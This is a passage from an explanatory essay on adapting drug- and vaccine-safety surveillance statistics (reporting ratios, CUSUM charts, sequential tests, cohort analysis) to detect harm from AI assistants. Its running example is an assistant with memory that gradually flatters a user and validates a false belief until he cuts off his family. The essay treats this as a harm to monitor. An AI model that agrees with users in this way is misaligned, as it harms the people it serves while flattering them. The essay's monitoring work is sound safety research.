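That is still only 3 reports for every 1,000 people harmed, but it is about six times as many as the users would send. More importantly, the relative isn't being flattered. As the man became more certain about his former colleague, he became less likely to complain, while his sister had more reason to worry.

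By August, however, the harm had led the man to stop speaking to his sister, the person best placed to report it. People who live alone or rarely see their families might have nobody to notice the harm. A system that relied on relatives would therefore receive more reports about users with close families and could miss some of the most isolated users.

Relatives can also be wrong. A parent might blame an assistant for a decision the user made freely, such as leaving a job or a marriage. Relatives' reports should be a reason to look further, as reports about medicines are, but should not count as proof that the user's judgement has failed.

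Clinicians could report too, but they would need to know that an assistant might be involved. Doctors in Germany have a professional duty to report drug reactions, but *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a survey in which only 43 per cent of GPs were aware of this duty. Doctors would be even less familiar with reporting harm from software. A psychiatrist who routinely asked new patients whether they discussed their worries with an AI, and what responses they usually got, would be much more likely to notice the assistant's possible role.

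Hospitals could also search their records instead of waiting for a clinician to report. The Swiss researchers are testing a method that uses diagnosis codes to find admissions that drug reactions may have caused, so that staff can check and report them. A similar search could find patients admitted with delusions, but it would not show which of them used an AI assistant unless someone had asked and recorded the answer.

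Consent is a harder problem. Participants in the Woodnewton study strongly expected that anyone reporting on a user's behalf would need the user's permission. The man would refuse, so requiring permission would exclude cases like his. A reasonable compromise would let his sister report what she had seen and heard herself, without naming him, and require his permission or some other legal authority before anyone read his conversations. Her report would then contain the false accusation and the estrangement, but not the replies that might explain them.

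## Finding a pattern by comparing products

Suppose the sister's report does reach a database, along with thousands of others. It proves little by itself, because people accuse colleagues and fall out with relatives for many reasons. Analysts would want to know whether such reports are unusually common for this assistant. They cannot calculate a rate without exposure figures, but they can use disproportionality analysis to compare the assistant with other products. In *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) call this the most common quantitative way to find safety signals for medicines.

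### The two-by-two table

The numbers here are invented. A database holds 21,000 reports on AI assistants, 1,000 of them about product A. Coders have labelled some reports "harmful agreement", meaning the assistant went along with its user and harm followed.

| | Harmful agreement | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other products | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
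| All products | 230 | 20,770 | 21,000 |

The **proportional reporting ratio** (PRR) divides the harm's share of product A's reports by its share of the other products' reports:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 20,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0

The **reporting odds ratio** (ROR) does the same with odds, the number of reports of the harm for each report of anything else:

ROR = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (200 ÷ 19,800) ≈ 3.06

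The PRR and ROR are close because harmful agreement is a small part of the reports on every product. If it made up half of the reports on product A and a quarter of the reports on the other products, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

The **information component** (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number to expect if the product and the harm had nothing to do with each other. Harmful agreement accounts for 230 of all 21,000 reports, so product A's 1,000 reports should include the same share:

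expected = 1,000 × 230 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 10.95

*IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))* = log₂(30.5 ÷ 11.45) ≈ 1.4

*Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses the information component (IC). An IC of 0 means the database holds as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports.

Product A has about 2.7 times the expected number of reports of harmful agreement. This is lower than its PRR of 3.0 because its own 30 reports raise the expected number. The difference is small because product A accounts for only 1,000 of the 21,000 reports. If it accounted for half of all reports, its expected number would be half of all reports of harmful agreement, so it could have at most twice the expected number, even if every one of those reports concerned it. A few assistants could easily dominate a database of AI reports, so analysts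 would do better to use the PRR or ROR, which leave the product being examined out of the comparison group.

### Why small counts need shrinking

Suppose product C has only one report in the database, and it concerns harmful agreement. The expected number of such reports is about 0.011, so this single report gives product C 91 times as many as expected.

The halves in the IC formula deal with this by reducing product C's ratio from 91 to 1.5 ÷ 0.511, or about 2.9, while barely changing product A's, which goes from 2.74 to 2.66. Statisticians call this **shrinkage**. It helps because a large database contains a huge number of product–harm pairs, most of them unrelated, and the more pairs there are, the more likely it is that some will have a high ratio by chance (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025, *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*).

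The adjustment also follows from a Bayesian analysis. Let N be the observed number of reports, E the expected number and λ the true ratio between them, so that N follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. The analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of λ is before seeing the pair's data. If the prior is a gamma distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, the mean of λ after seeing the data is (N + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5).

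The **empirical Bayes geometric mean** (EBGM) uses a prior estimated from the database itself, which is what "empirical" refers to. In the method that William DuMouchel published in 1999, the prior is a mixture of two gamma distributions:

g(λ) = w × gamma(λ; α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × gamma(λ; α₂, β₂)

One distribution can describe the many pairs with a ratio near 1, and the other the few with a higher ratio. A computer chooses the five parameters (w, α₁, β₁, α₂ and β₂) that best fit the counts for all the pairs. It then combines this prior with the reports on one pair to obtain a range of plausible values of λ, and summarises them by averaging their logarithms and converting back:

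EBGM = exp(E[ln λ | N])

Here E[…] means the average, not the expected count. Using logarithms reduces the influence of very high but unlikely values. With the simple 0.5 prior, the geometric mean would be about 2.6 for product A and 2.0 for product C. A real EBGM would depend on the rest of the database, and product C's could be much closer to 1 if high ratios were rare there.

### Deciding what to investigate

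Analysts usually judge a ratio by the lower end of its uncertainty interval, which is further below the ratio itself when there are few reports. For the ROR it is:

exp(ln 3.06 − 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/200 + 1/19,800)) ≈ 2.07

The table applies some common thresholds to product A. The thresholds for the first three measures come from *Evaluation and study of adverse reactions to imiglucerase*, a paper about an enzyme treatment. The EBGM threshold comes from *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*.

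| Measure | Common threshold | Product A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, lower bound above 1 | 3.0, lower bound 2.05 |
| ROR | At least 3 reports, lower bound above 1 | 30 reports, lower bound 2.07 |
| IC | Lower bound above 0 | 0.80 |
| EBGM | Lower bound above 2 | About 1.9 with the simple prior |

Product A passes three of the tests and narrowly misses the fourth, even though all four use the same table.

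The minimum number of reports keeps a couple of anecdotes from triggering an investigation. According to *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires at least three reports in its EudraVigilance database for medicines under additional monitoring, many of them new, and five for others. In its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), EMA prefers to limit false alarms by raising this minimum rather than the required ratio, because a real harm may increase risk only slightly.

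A pair that passes is called a **signal of disproportionate reporting**. The name can mislead, because the signal is only a statistical flag. Fusaroli and colleagues say analysts should not present it as a suspected causal link until they have checked it against other evidence and, where possible, read the individual reports.

### When the other products drift too

Now suppose the other assistants become more agreeable as well, and their reports of harmful agreement rise from 200 to 600 out of 20,000. Product A still has 30 out of 1,000:

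PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (600 ÷ 20,000) = 3% ÷ 3% = 1

The ROR is also 1, the expected number of reports is 30, and the IC is 0. Product A no longer stands out on any of these measures, even though it has as many reports of harmful agreement as before and the total in the database has risen from 230 to 630.

Disproportionality analysis fails for these AI assistants because, as EMA explains, it assumes that the comparison reports cover a diverse set of products, most of them unrelated to the harm. That assumption is reasonable for EudraVigilance, which by Candore's count covered about half a million drugs and 10 million reports in 2016, but less so for a small number of assistants that rely on similar kinds of memory.

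Drug databases have a milder version of this problem, called **masking**, in which many reports of a harm for one product hide a signal for another. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, studied almost 50,000 drug–event pairs. Masking affected about 60 per cent of pairs in EudraVigilance, but it was substantial in only 0.003 per cent, mainly for rarely reported events. Removing the product that did most of the masking revealed 974 more flags in EudraVigilance, including some for true reactions.

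The distortion can be much worse for a particular harm. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* looked at US reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, and included 34 drugs with no known link to it as a check. Their RORs should have been near 1, but the median was 0.16. More than half of the osteonecrosis reports named either drugs that slow bone loss or HIV drugs that had been the subject of lawsuits. Without those reports, the median rose to 0.38, and removing steroid reports too raised it only to 0.44. Lawsuits against AI companies could distort a database in the same way. EMA leaves litigation cases out of its ROR calculations but still reads them when it evaluates a signal.

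Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, give a formula for how much a ratio would change if analysts removed a masking product. Suppose one rival, product B, accounts for 450 of the 600 rival reports of harmful agreement and 5,000 of the 20,000 rival reports overall. For the PRR, the masking ratio is:

(1 + 450/150) ÷ (1 + 5,000/15,000) = 4 ÷ 1.33 = 3

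Removing product B would therefore multiply product A's PRR by 3 and bring the signal back. But if the rivals have all drifted equally, product B accounts for only 150 of the 600 reports:

(1 + 150/450) ÷ (1 + 5,000/15,000) = 1.33 ÷ 1.33 = 1

Removing it changes nothing, and neither would removing any other rival. Unmasking depends on having some products left that the harm has not affected.

However, assistants may drift by different amounts, since memory affected some models much more than others in the tests by Jain and colleagues. Comparing products could identify the worst assistants but would miss a problem they all shared.

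Changing the comparison group can help. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared several ADHD drugs with one another, but methylphenidate accounted for 51.3 per cent of the pool. When the researchers used methylphenidate alone as the comparison, the signals for the remaining drugs became 4.8 times as strong. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tests another approach, calculating PRRs within one therapeutic area.

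Comparing an AI assistant's incident reports only with those of other assistants would hide problems they all share. Including products such as spreadsheets and maps would make every assistant stand out for harmful agreement, because those products cannot agree with a user. The most useful comparison may be with reports about the same assistant with its memory off.

### How well these methods find known drug reactions

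PROTECT, a European research project that ran from 2009 to 2015, tested these methods more thoroughly than anyone had before. It was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. In its main comparison, researchers applied 15 detection rules to reports on 220 products in seven databases and checked each month which known reactions the rules had flagged.

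EMA's *PROTECT* (2016) reports that the measures were equally effective and that the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of measure. An AI regulator could therefore use the reporting odds ratio (ROR) because it is simple, and concentrate on setting the threshold.

Researchers judge such a rule by three things. Sensitivity is the share of known reactions that it flags, precision is the share of its flags that correspond to known reactions, and timeliness is how soon the flags appear. Candore gives results for EudraVigilance, using rules that require the lower bound of the ROR to be above 1:

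| Minimum number of reports | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 35.6% | 15.3% |

For every 100 known reactions, the three-report rule would catch about 41 and raise about 370 flags. The five-report rule would catch about 36 and raise about 230. Both rules would miss most known reactions, and most of their flags would not match a known reaction, though some of these may be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet.

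This is why EMA does not rely on ratios alone. It also keeps a list of **designated medical events**, serious conditions that medicines often cause, and highlights reports of them even when the ratio is ordinary. On pairs that the three-report rule had not flagged, the list had a sensitivity of 15.7 per cent and a precision of 14.4 per cent. When EMA combined the revised statistical and clinical rules, the number of pairs highlighted for review fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. The rise in validated signals is based on very few cases, but the reduction in review work is large. A similar list for AI could include violence or a break with family after months of conversation about one belief, and it would still work if every assistant had drifted.

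Speed is the best argument for disproportionality analysis. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* cites evidence that these methods find signals years earlier than traditional manual review. EMA suggests measuring the delay from a medicine's approval to its first flag. For an adaptive assistant, that measure would combine the time a harm takes to develop with the time the system takes to detect it. If the harm takes eight months of use to develop, no system could flag it in the product's first eight months, so it would be fairer to start measuring when the first users reach eight months of use.

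Comparing products can still work when a reaction begins long after a person starts taking a drug. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* tested the method on drug reactions with a long onset and found a sensitivity of 60 to 87 per cent and a precision of 93 to 100 per cent. These figures are far better than EudraVigilance's, but the two tests used different sets of known reactions, and EMA warns that results depend heavily on that choice. The figures still suggest that comparing products can reveal slow harms if people recognise them, report them and name the right product.

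There is no agreed list of confirmed behavioural harms from AI on which to test a detection rule. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 could be included in one, but it was a sudden change for everyone, so a rule that caught it might still miss gradual changes in behaviour.

### What the ratios cannot show

Fusaroli and colleagues wrote the READUS-PV reporting guidelines with a panel of 34 experts because researchers often misuse disproportionality. More than 75 per cent of published studies left out details that readers needed to understand or repeat the analysis, and more than two-thirds of authors over- or misinterpreted their results. The guidelines require researchers to state that disproportionality alone cannot prove causation or measure incidence, the rate at which a harm occurs.

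A PRR of 3 therefore doesn't mean that product A is three times as dangerous. Suppose its provider fixes a billing fault, and 500 complaints about bills disappear from the table. The 30 reports of harmful agreement now make up 6 per cent of product A's reports instead of 3, and the PRR doubles to 6, even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

The opposite error is more worrying. If product A's flattery made the affected users a third as likely to complain, the product would have 10 reports of harmful agreement out of 980, and its PRR would fall to about 1.02.

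PROTECT also compared PRRs with the risks that formal studies had estimated for known drug reactions. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) records that the two were correlated, even when the PRRs came from incident reports made before the reactions were publicly known. A high PRR is therefore some evidence of a higher risk, but it doesn't measure that risk. The correlation may not hold for a harm that makes its victims less likely to complain.

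### What counts as one product?

Each drug's row in the table usually represents its active ingredient. Under READUS-PV, researchers should state whether they counted ingredients, brand names or salts (chemical variants of an ingredient), and why. Choosing what to count as one product is harder for AI because the AI's memory is different for each user.

| Each row is | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
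|---|---|---|
| A brand or model | A provider whose assistant stands out | Combines versions and memory settings |
| A model version | A harmful update | Combines people with and without memory |
| A version with memory on or off | A harm that memory makes worse | Few reports if almost everyone leaves memory on |
| A type of adaptation, such as notes, retrieval or individual training | Which mechanism to fix | Reporters rarely know which one was involved |
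| One user's assistant | Nothing by comparison | One or two reports in each row |

Giving the man's assistant a row of its own would turn it into product C, with an enormous ratio based on a single report.

Splitting by memory setting is more promising. Suppose half of product A's 1,000 reports come from people with memory on, including 25 of the 30 about harmful agreement, and the other half from people with memory off:

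PRR = (25 ÷ 500) ÷ (5 ÷ 500) = 5

The lower bound is about 1.9, so this would pass the usual test. It would also pass if every rival had drifted, because the calculation doesn't use their reports. The comparison isn't entirely fair because people who leave memory on may use the assistant more or confide in it more. It would still give the provider a specific reason to look at memory.

Dividing reports into finer categories soon leaves too few in each to compare. If analysts also divided product A by four model versions, the five memory-off reports would average just over one per version. With five versions, three memory settings and four types of adaptation, there would be 60 rows for 30 reports of harmful agreement, and most rows would contain none. Adding rows also increases the number of false alarms. If analysts checked 60 rows against 20 harms, they would test 1,200 pairs. Even if none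 of the pairs were related, a test that wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of them would produce about 30 flags.

In PROTECT's work on subgroups, analysing reports separately by age, country or continent gave the largest gains in precision. This suggests that some division is worthwhile, though EMA cautions that small databases may not benefit. A sensible routine for AI would be to compare model versions with memory on and off, and to keep finer details in each record to examine when something stands out. The reporting form would have to collect the version and settings automatically, because users rarely know them. When a relative files the report, the provider would have to look them up.

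However, memory being on does not show what the assistant has learned, so analysts might want a row for "assistants that have learned to agree". If they assigned reports to that row because the complaint was about agreement, the comparison would be circular, since nearly every report in the row would describe harmful agreement whatever the product was like. To avoid this, the provider would have to classify the notes behind every report, including complaints about bills, by the same rule and without knowing what the complaint was. For example, the rule could be whether the notes include an instruction to avoid disagreement.

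### Agreeing on names for behavioural harms

The columns need as much care as the rows. Suppose the rivals do have 600 reports of harmful agreement, but some of their providers file 400 of them under "tone". The table then shows only 200 for the rivals, which puts product A's PRR back at 3.0 and makes product A look the worst, even though its provider labelled its reports correctly.

Terms that are too narrow split reports of the same problem into groups too small to show a pattern. If coders divided product A's 30 reports of harmful agreement equally among ten terms, such as "flattery", "validated a false belief" and "stopped questioning the user", each term would have three reports and none would meet a five-report minimum. A term that is too broad can also hide the pattern by including problems that are equally common in every product. Suppose "bad answer" covered both harmful agreement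 and factual mistakes, and factual mistakes alone made up 27 per cent of the reports on every product. Product A would have 300 "bad answer" reports out of 1,000, and the other products would have 5,600 out of 20,000. The PRR would be 1.07, too close to 1 to suggest a problem specific to product A.

For medicines, MedDRA's preferred terms work well enough, and PROTECT found no overall benefit in replacing them with the dictionary's standard groupings. EMA does allow analysts to combine terms that are effectively synonyms, which it tests by asking whether someone reporting a single case could be expected to choose between them without a specialist's evaluation. "Flattery" and "excessive praise" would probably count as synonyms, but "flattery" and "stopped mentioning ordinary explanations" would not, because a user could tell them apart by looking at the replies.

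AI providers and regulators would have to agree on such terms before comparing products, and the terms should describe what someone could observe. "Harmful agreement" works as an example but would be a poor code, because it combines what the assistant did with a judgement that this caused harm. Separate codes for the behaviour and its effect, like those in device reports, would let analysts count either one. The sister's report could then go under "estrangement from family" straight away, and the behaviour code could stay blank until someone with permission had read the conversations.

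## Finding a gradual change over time

Analysts can compare an AI assistant with its own past, which can reveal problems that comparing assistants with one another would miss because they all share them. The simplest way is to count the reports about it each month and look for a rise. But counts vary by chance, so anyone who checks often enough will eventually see a few high months even if nothing has changed.

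### Adding up small increases

A **cumulative sum chart**, or CUSUM, can catch a small increase that persists, even if no single month looks alarming. It needs a regular series of counts and a good estimate of their normal level. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, describe a version for rare events:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Yₜ − k)

Here Yₜ is the number of reports in month t, and the sum C starts at zero. A month with more than k reports pushes the sum up, and a month with fewer pulls it down, though never below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. If the normal level is λ₀ reports a month and analysts want to detect a rise to λ₁, the standard choice for k, the reference value, is:

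k = (λ₁ − λ₀) ÷ ln(λ₁ ÷ λ₀)

Suppose an assistant causes 1,000 harms a month, and this rises evenly to 2,000 over the next year. If people report 0.6 per cent of them, as in the earlier invented example of a sudden harm, the expected number of reports rises from 6 a month to 12. The reference value for detecting a doubling is 6 ÷ ln 2, or about 8.66. With a threshold of 8, the chart develops like this:

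| Month | Expected reports | Difference from 8.66 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 6.5 to 8.5 | Below zero | 0 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 1.34 | 2.53 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 1.84 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 2.34 | 6.72 |
| 11 | 11.5 | 2.84 | 9.56 |

The alarm comes in month 11. If people reported 6 per cent of harms, expected reports would rise from 60 to 120, the reference value would be about 86.6, and the sum would pass 8 in month 7. Compared with a steady rate of 1,000 harms a month, the assistant would have caused about 2,300 more harms by month 7 and 5,500 more by month 11.

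Real counts scatter around this path. A month with 9 expected reports could easily have 5 or 13, so the alarm could come months earlier or later.

The threshold limits false alarms. In this example, a sum above 8 means that some recent run of counts is more than 256 (2⁸) times as likely with a doubling of reports as with no change. If nothing had changed, the average wait for a false alarm would therefore be at least 256 months, or about 21 years. A regulator running 100 such charts could still get four or five false alarms a year.

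This protection depends on knowing the normal level. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation to estimate it from at least 200 earlier counts, which would take more than 16 years of monthly data. They show that even 200 counts can be too few when reports are rare, and propose a way to set the threshold that allows for uncertainty in the estimate. When they tried this method on past chikungunya infections among travellers, using prior knowledge of the disease, it detected nine major outbreaks and raised one false alarm. An AI assistant that gets a new model several times a year may never have a stable period long enough to use as a baseline.

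Having few reports is a bigger problem when the drift is slow. If 0.05 per cent of harms were reported, as in the earlier example of slow drift, the expected number of reports would rise from one every two months to one a month. Even if harms then stayed at 2,000 a month, the expected path would not reach the threshold until month 37.

Analysts could tune the chart to detect a rise of 25 per cent instead of a doubling, and raise the threshold to keep the same limit on false alarms. If 6 per cent of harms are reported, the alarm would then come in month 5 instead of month 7, but if 0.6 per cent are reported, it would still come in month 11.

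### Weekly checks on a childhood vaccine

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a network of American health plans that works with the CDC and covers more than nine million people. It searches their medical records instead of waiting for reports, which makes it a form of active surveillance. Since 2005 it has checked new vaccines every week.

If an ordinary statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, repeating it every week raises the overall chance far above that. The **sequential probability ratio test**, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, accounts for repeated testing, but analysts had to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to test for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that testing one vaccine for a 20 per cent increase and for a doubling led to opposite conclusions.

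The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the **maximized sequential probability ratio test**, or MaxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula:

LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

Here c is the number of harms so far and μ is the number expected if the vaccine has no effect. The LLR, or log likelihood ratio, measures how much better the data fit an increased risk than an unchanged one. The LLR is zero if c is no higher than μ.

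Before monitoring begins, analysts choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm over the whole period, usually 5 per cent, and a point at which to stop. These determine the critical value that the LLR must reach to raise an alarm. The critical value is 3.63 if monitoring stops at 20 expected harms and 4.07 if it stops at 200, because longer monitoring creates more opportunities for a false alarm. Kulldorff and Silva found that, with a limit of 20 expected harms and a true doubling of risk, requiring at least three harms before an alarm raises the chance of detection from 92.1 to 93.6 per cent and makes the average alarm slightly earlier.

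The Datalink used MaxSPRT to monitor MMRV, a vaccine that combines protection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Each week, analysts compared seizures among children aged 12 to 23 months in the 42 days after vaccination with the number they expected from past rates. According to Pediatric News (2008), the alarm came in the week of 11 February 2007, after 25,779 doses. There had been 59 seizures, compared with an expected 38:

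LLR = 38 − 59 + 59 × ln(59 ÷ 38) ≈ 5.0

Kulldorff and Silva's critical values reach only 4.32 even for monitoring that continues to 1,000 expected harms, so this was strong evidence.

Researchers then compared 83,107 children who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received the chickenpox vaccine separately on the same day as the other three. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports that the risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was about twice as high with MMRV, or one additional seizure caused by fever for every 2,300 doses. CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* records that the committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine in February 2008, a year after the alarm.

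Spontaneous reports can sometimes reveal a problem as quickly as sequential testing. In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) applied a sequential test, MaxSPRT, to old data on RotaShield, the vaccine that caused bowel blockages. The test would have raised an alarm in May 1999, about when people first noticed the reports in VAERS.

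An alarm from MaxSPRT also needs checking. In January 2023 the Datalink raised one about strokes in people aged 65 and over who had received an updated Covid-19 vaccine. According to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, the signal weakened over eight weeks, and no other monitoring system had found the same pattern.

MaxSPRT would be difficult to use for slow drift. Lieu and colleagues recommend it for clearly defined harms that begin suddenly, because when a harm begins gradually, someone would probably have to read the medical records to establish whether it began before vaccination. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 recent studies that used this kind of rapid monitoring, all of vaccines. They suggest this is partly because vaccination is brief and its harms tend to appear within a known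 period, whereas some harms from other medicines take months or years to appear.

Late information also causes problems. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests assume data from earlier checks will not change. Some Datalink studies therefore wait 12 weeks for records to become complete. If the man's sister reported in December that the trouble had begun in May, her report would change a count that analysts had tested months earlier.

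### One curve with three explanations

Suppose the chart raises its alarm in month 11. The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = users × harms per user × reporting fraction

Doubling any one of them has the same effect:

| What doubles | Users | Monthly harms per 1,000 users | Share reported | Reports a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 500,000 | 2 → 4 | 0.6% | 6 → 12 |
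| Users | 500,000 → 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.6% | 6 → 12 |
| Reporting | 500,000 | 2 | 0.6% → 1.2% | 6 → 12 |

Analysts could identify the second case from the number of people who used the assistant each month. Reports per million users would stay at 12 if only the number of users had doubled, and would rise to 24 in the other two cases. Analysts can build this into the chart by replacing the fixed normal level of 6 with the number of reports they would expect from that month's users. Hours of use would also help, since someone who talks to an assistant for three hours a day has more exposure than someone who asks it for a recipe once a week.

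Exposure data cannot show whether reports rose because harm increased or because people reported more of it. Analysts could check whether complaints about unrelated things, such as billing, rose at the same time, which would suggest that people had become more willing to complain. But publicity can increase reports of one harm alone. It would be better to ask a new random sample of users the same questions every month, because the answers would not depend on who chose to report.

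Even medical records can mislead in this way. When Davis and his colleagues tested their system on two whooping cough vaccines, the newer one seemed to cause more seizures than the older one, contrary to earlier trials. The recorded rate of seizures had risen sharply over the same years, most likely because the health plans had improved their data collection. Once the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk of seizures.

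An early rise in reports can still be useful. *Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* analyzed past Japanese reports on aortic stent grafts, tubes that reinforce a weakened artery. Its method, which looks for when a series changes level, found that reports of leaks increased one to two years before the regulator issued an alert. The researchers caution that this does not mean they would have acted before the regulator, because the method does not determine what level of risk justifies an alert.

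### Counting from each user's first day

Drift that depends on how long someone has used an assistant may not show up in monthly totals, even with perfect exposure data. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, 100,000 people start using an assistant every quarter and leave after a year. Each group sends 2 reports of harmful agreement in its first quarter of use, and the number doubles every quarter after that.

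| Started using | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun last year | 16 | | | |
| Jul–Sep last year | 8 | 16 | | |
| Oct–Dec last year | 4 | 8 | 16 | |
| Jan–Mar | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Apr–Jun | | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Jul–Sep | | | 2 | 4 |
| Oct–Dec | | | | 2 |
| **All reports** | **30** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

The total is 30 every quarter, always from 400,000 users, so a CUSUM would never raise an alarm except by chance. Yet every group's reports increase eightfold over its year of use. Lining the groups up by time since first use makes this obvious:

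| Quarter of use | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100,000 users | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The MMRV researchers did the same thing with children. Families had their children vaccinated on different dates over several years, so the seizures were spread across the calendar. When the researchers counted the days from each child's vaccination, they found that 45 of the 93 seizures after MMRV happened on days 7 to 10. If the seizures had been spread evenly over the 42 days, only about nine would have happened in those four days.

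Growth in users can make calendar-based rates even more misleading. If 300,000 people joined in one quarter instead of 100,000, there would be 34 reports from 600,000 users. The rate would fall from 7.5 to 5.7 per 100,000 because the newcomers had not used the assistant for long enough to be affected, and the provider might mistake this for an improvement.

When people stop using the assistant, their absence can hide a rise in harm. Suppose half of each group stopped before the fourth quarter. The remaining 50,000 would send 8 reports instead of 16. The full group sent 8 in the third quarter, so the harm would seem to have levelled off. Dividing by the number of people still using the assistant would give the correct rate of 16 reports per 100,000.

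But the people who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 users are easily flattered and send 10 reports a quarter between them, while the other 80,000 send none. If 60,000 of the 80,000 get bored and leave, the reporting rate rises from 10 to 25 per 100,000, even though the assistant treats everyone exactly as before. Analysts could discover this by checking the first-quarter rate among the 40,000 who stayed, which was already 25 per 100,000.

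Users can also wrongly appear to become safer over time if the worst-affected ones leave. Most participants in the Woodnewton study said they would delete a harmful app and tell nobody. If they did, analysts would need to contact some of them to find out why they left.

### What onset dates add

Drug researchers have looked for signals in the time between starting a medicine and having a reaction. This **time-to-onset analysis** needs both dates, and many reports lack at least one. *Post-marketing safety of ensifentrine in COPD* covers 823 US reports on a lung medicine, and the interval could be calculated for only 139 of them. An AI provider could get the date of first use from the user's account, but the man with the assistant would still have no date of onset to give.

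Some researchers summarise the intervals with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter, β, describes how risk changes with time. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* interprets a β below 1 as a risk that is highest soon after treatment starts, and a β above 1 as a risk that grows as treatment continues. Slow drift should produce a β above 1. However, a few late cases can reverse the result. In *Immune checkpoint inhibitors and myocarditis–myositis–myasthenia gravis overlap*, 53 reports on cancer drugs gave a β of 0.65. Leaving out the four reactions that began after more than a year raised it to 1.39.

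Other methods test whether the intervals for one product differ from those for other products. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* tried this on reactions with a typical onset of at least a week. The method flagged only 8 to 34 per cent of the known ones, far fewer than disproportionality analysis did. It flagged a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That threshold limits false alarms for a single test, but analysts who repeated the test every month would need a further correction.

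How long people use a product also affects the intervals they report. Karimi and colleagues compared reports of hepatitis (liver inflammation) for two groups of drugs. The typical interval was 7.5 days for drugs taken for up to three weeks, and 28 days for drugs taken for three months or more. One likely reason is that people are less likely to suspect a drug after they have stopped taking it. Similarly, if most people stopped using an AI assistant within a month, reports would make its harms look early even if the worst ones took a year to develop. Karimi and colleagues could not correct for this with standard survival analysis because the database did not show how many patients were still at risk at each point. An AI provider could get those numbers from its user accounts.

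### Tracking AI incidents like a disease

Public health agencies also have to act on incomplete counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose borrowing their practice of assigning a problem to a phase. Each class of AI incident, such as deepfake fraud, would be in one of six:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
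2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild.

The phase would suggest a response, from watching for early signs to compulsory reporting and audits.

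Abraham and colleagues tested the idea on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles their cars drive. They compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12. When they assigned phases to each series by the same rules, the phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, little better than the 9.7 per cent expected by chance.

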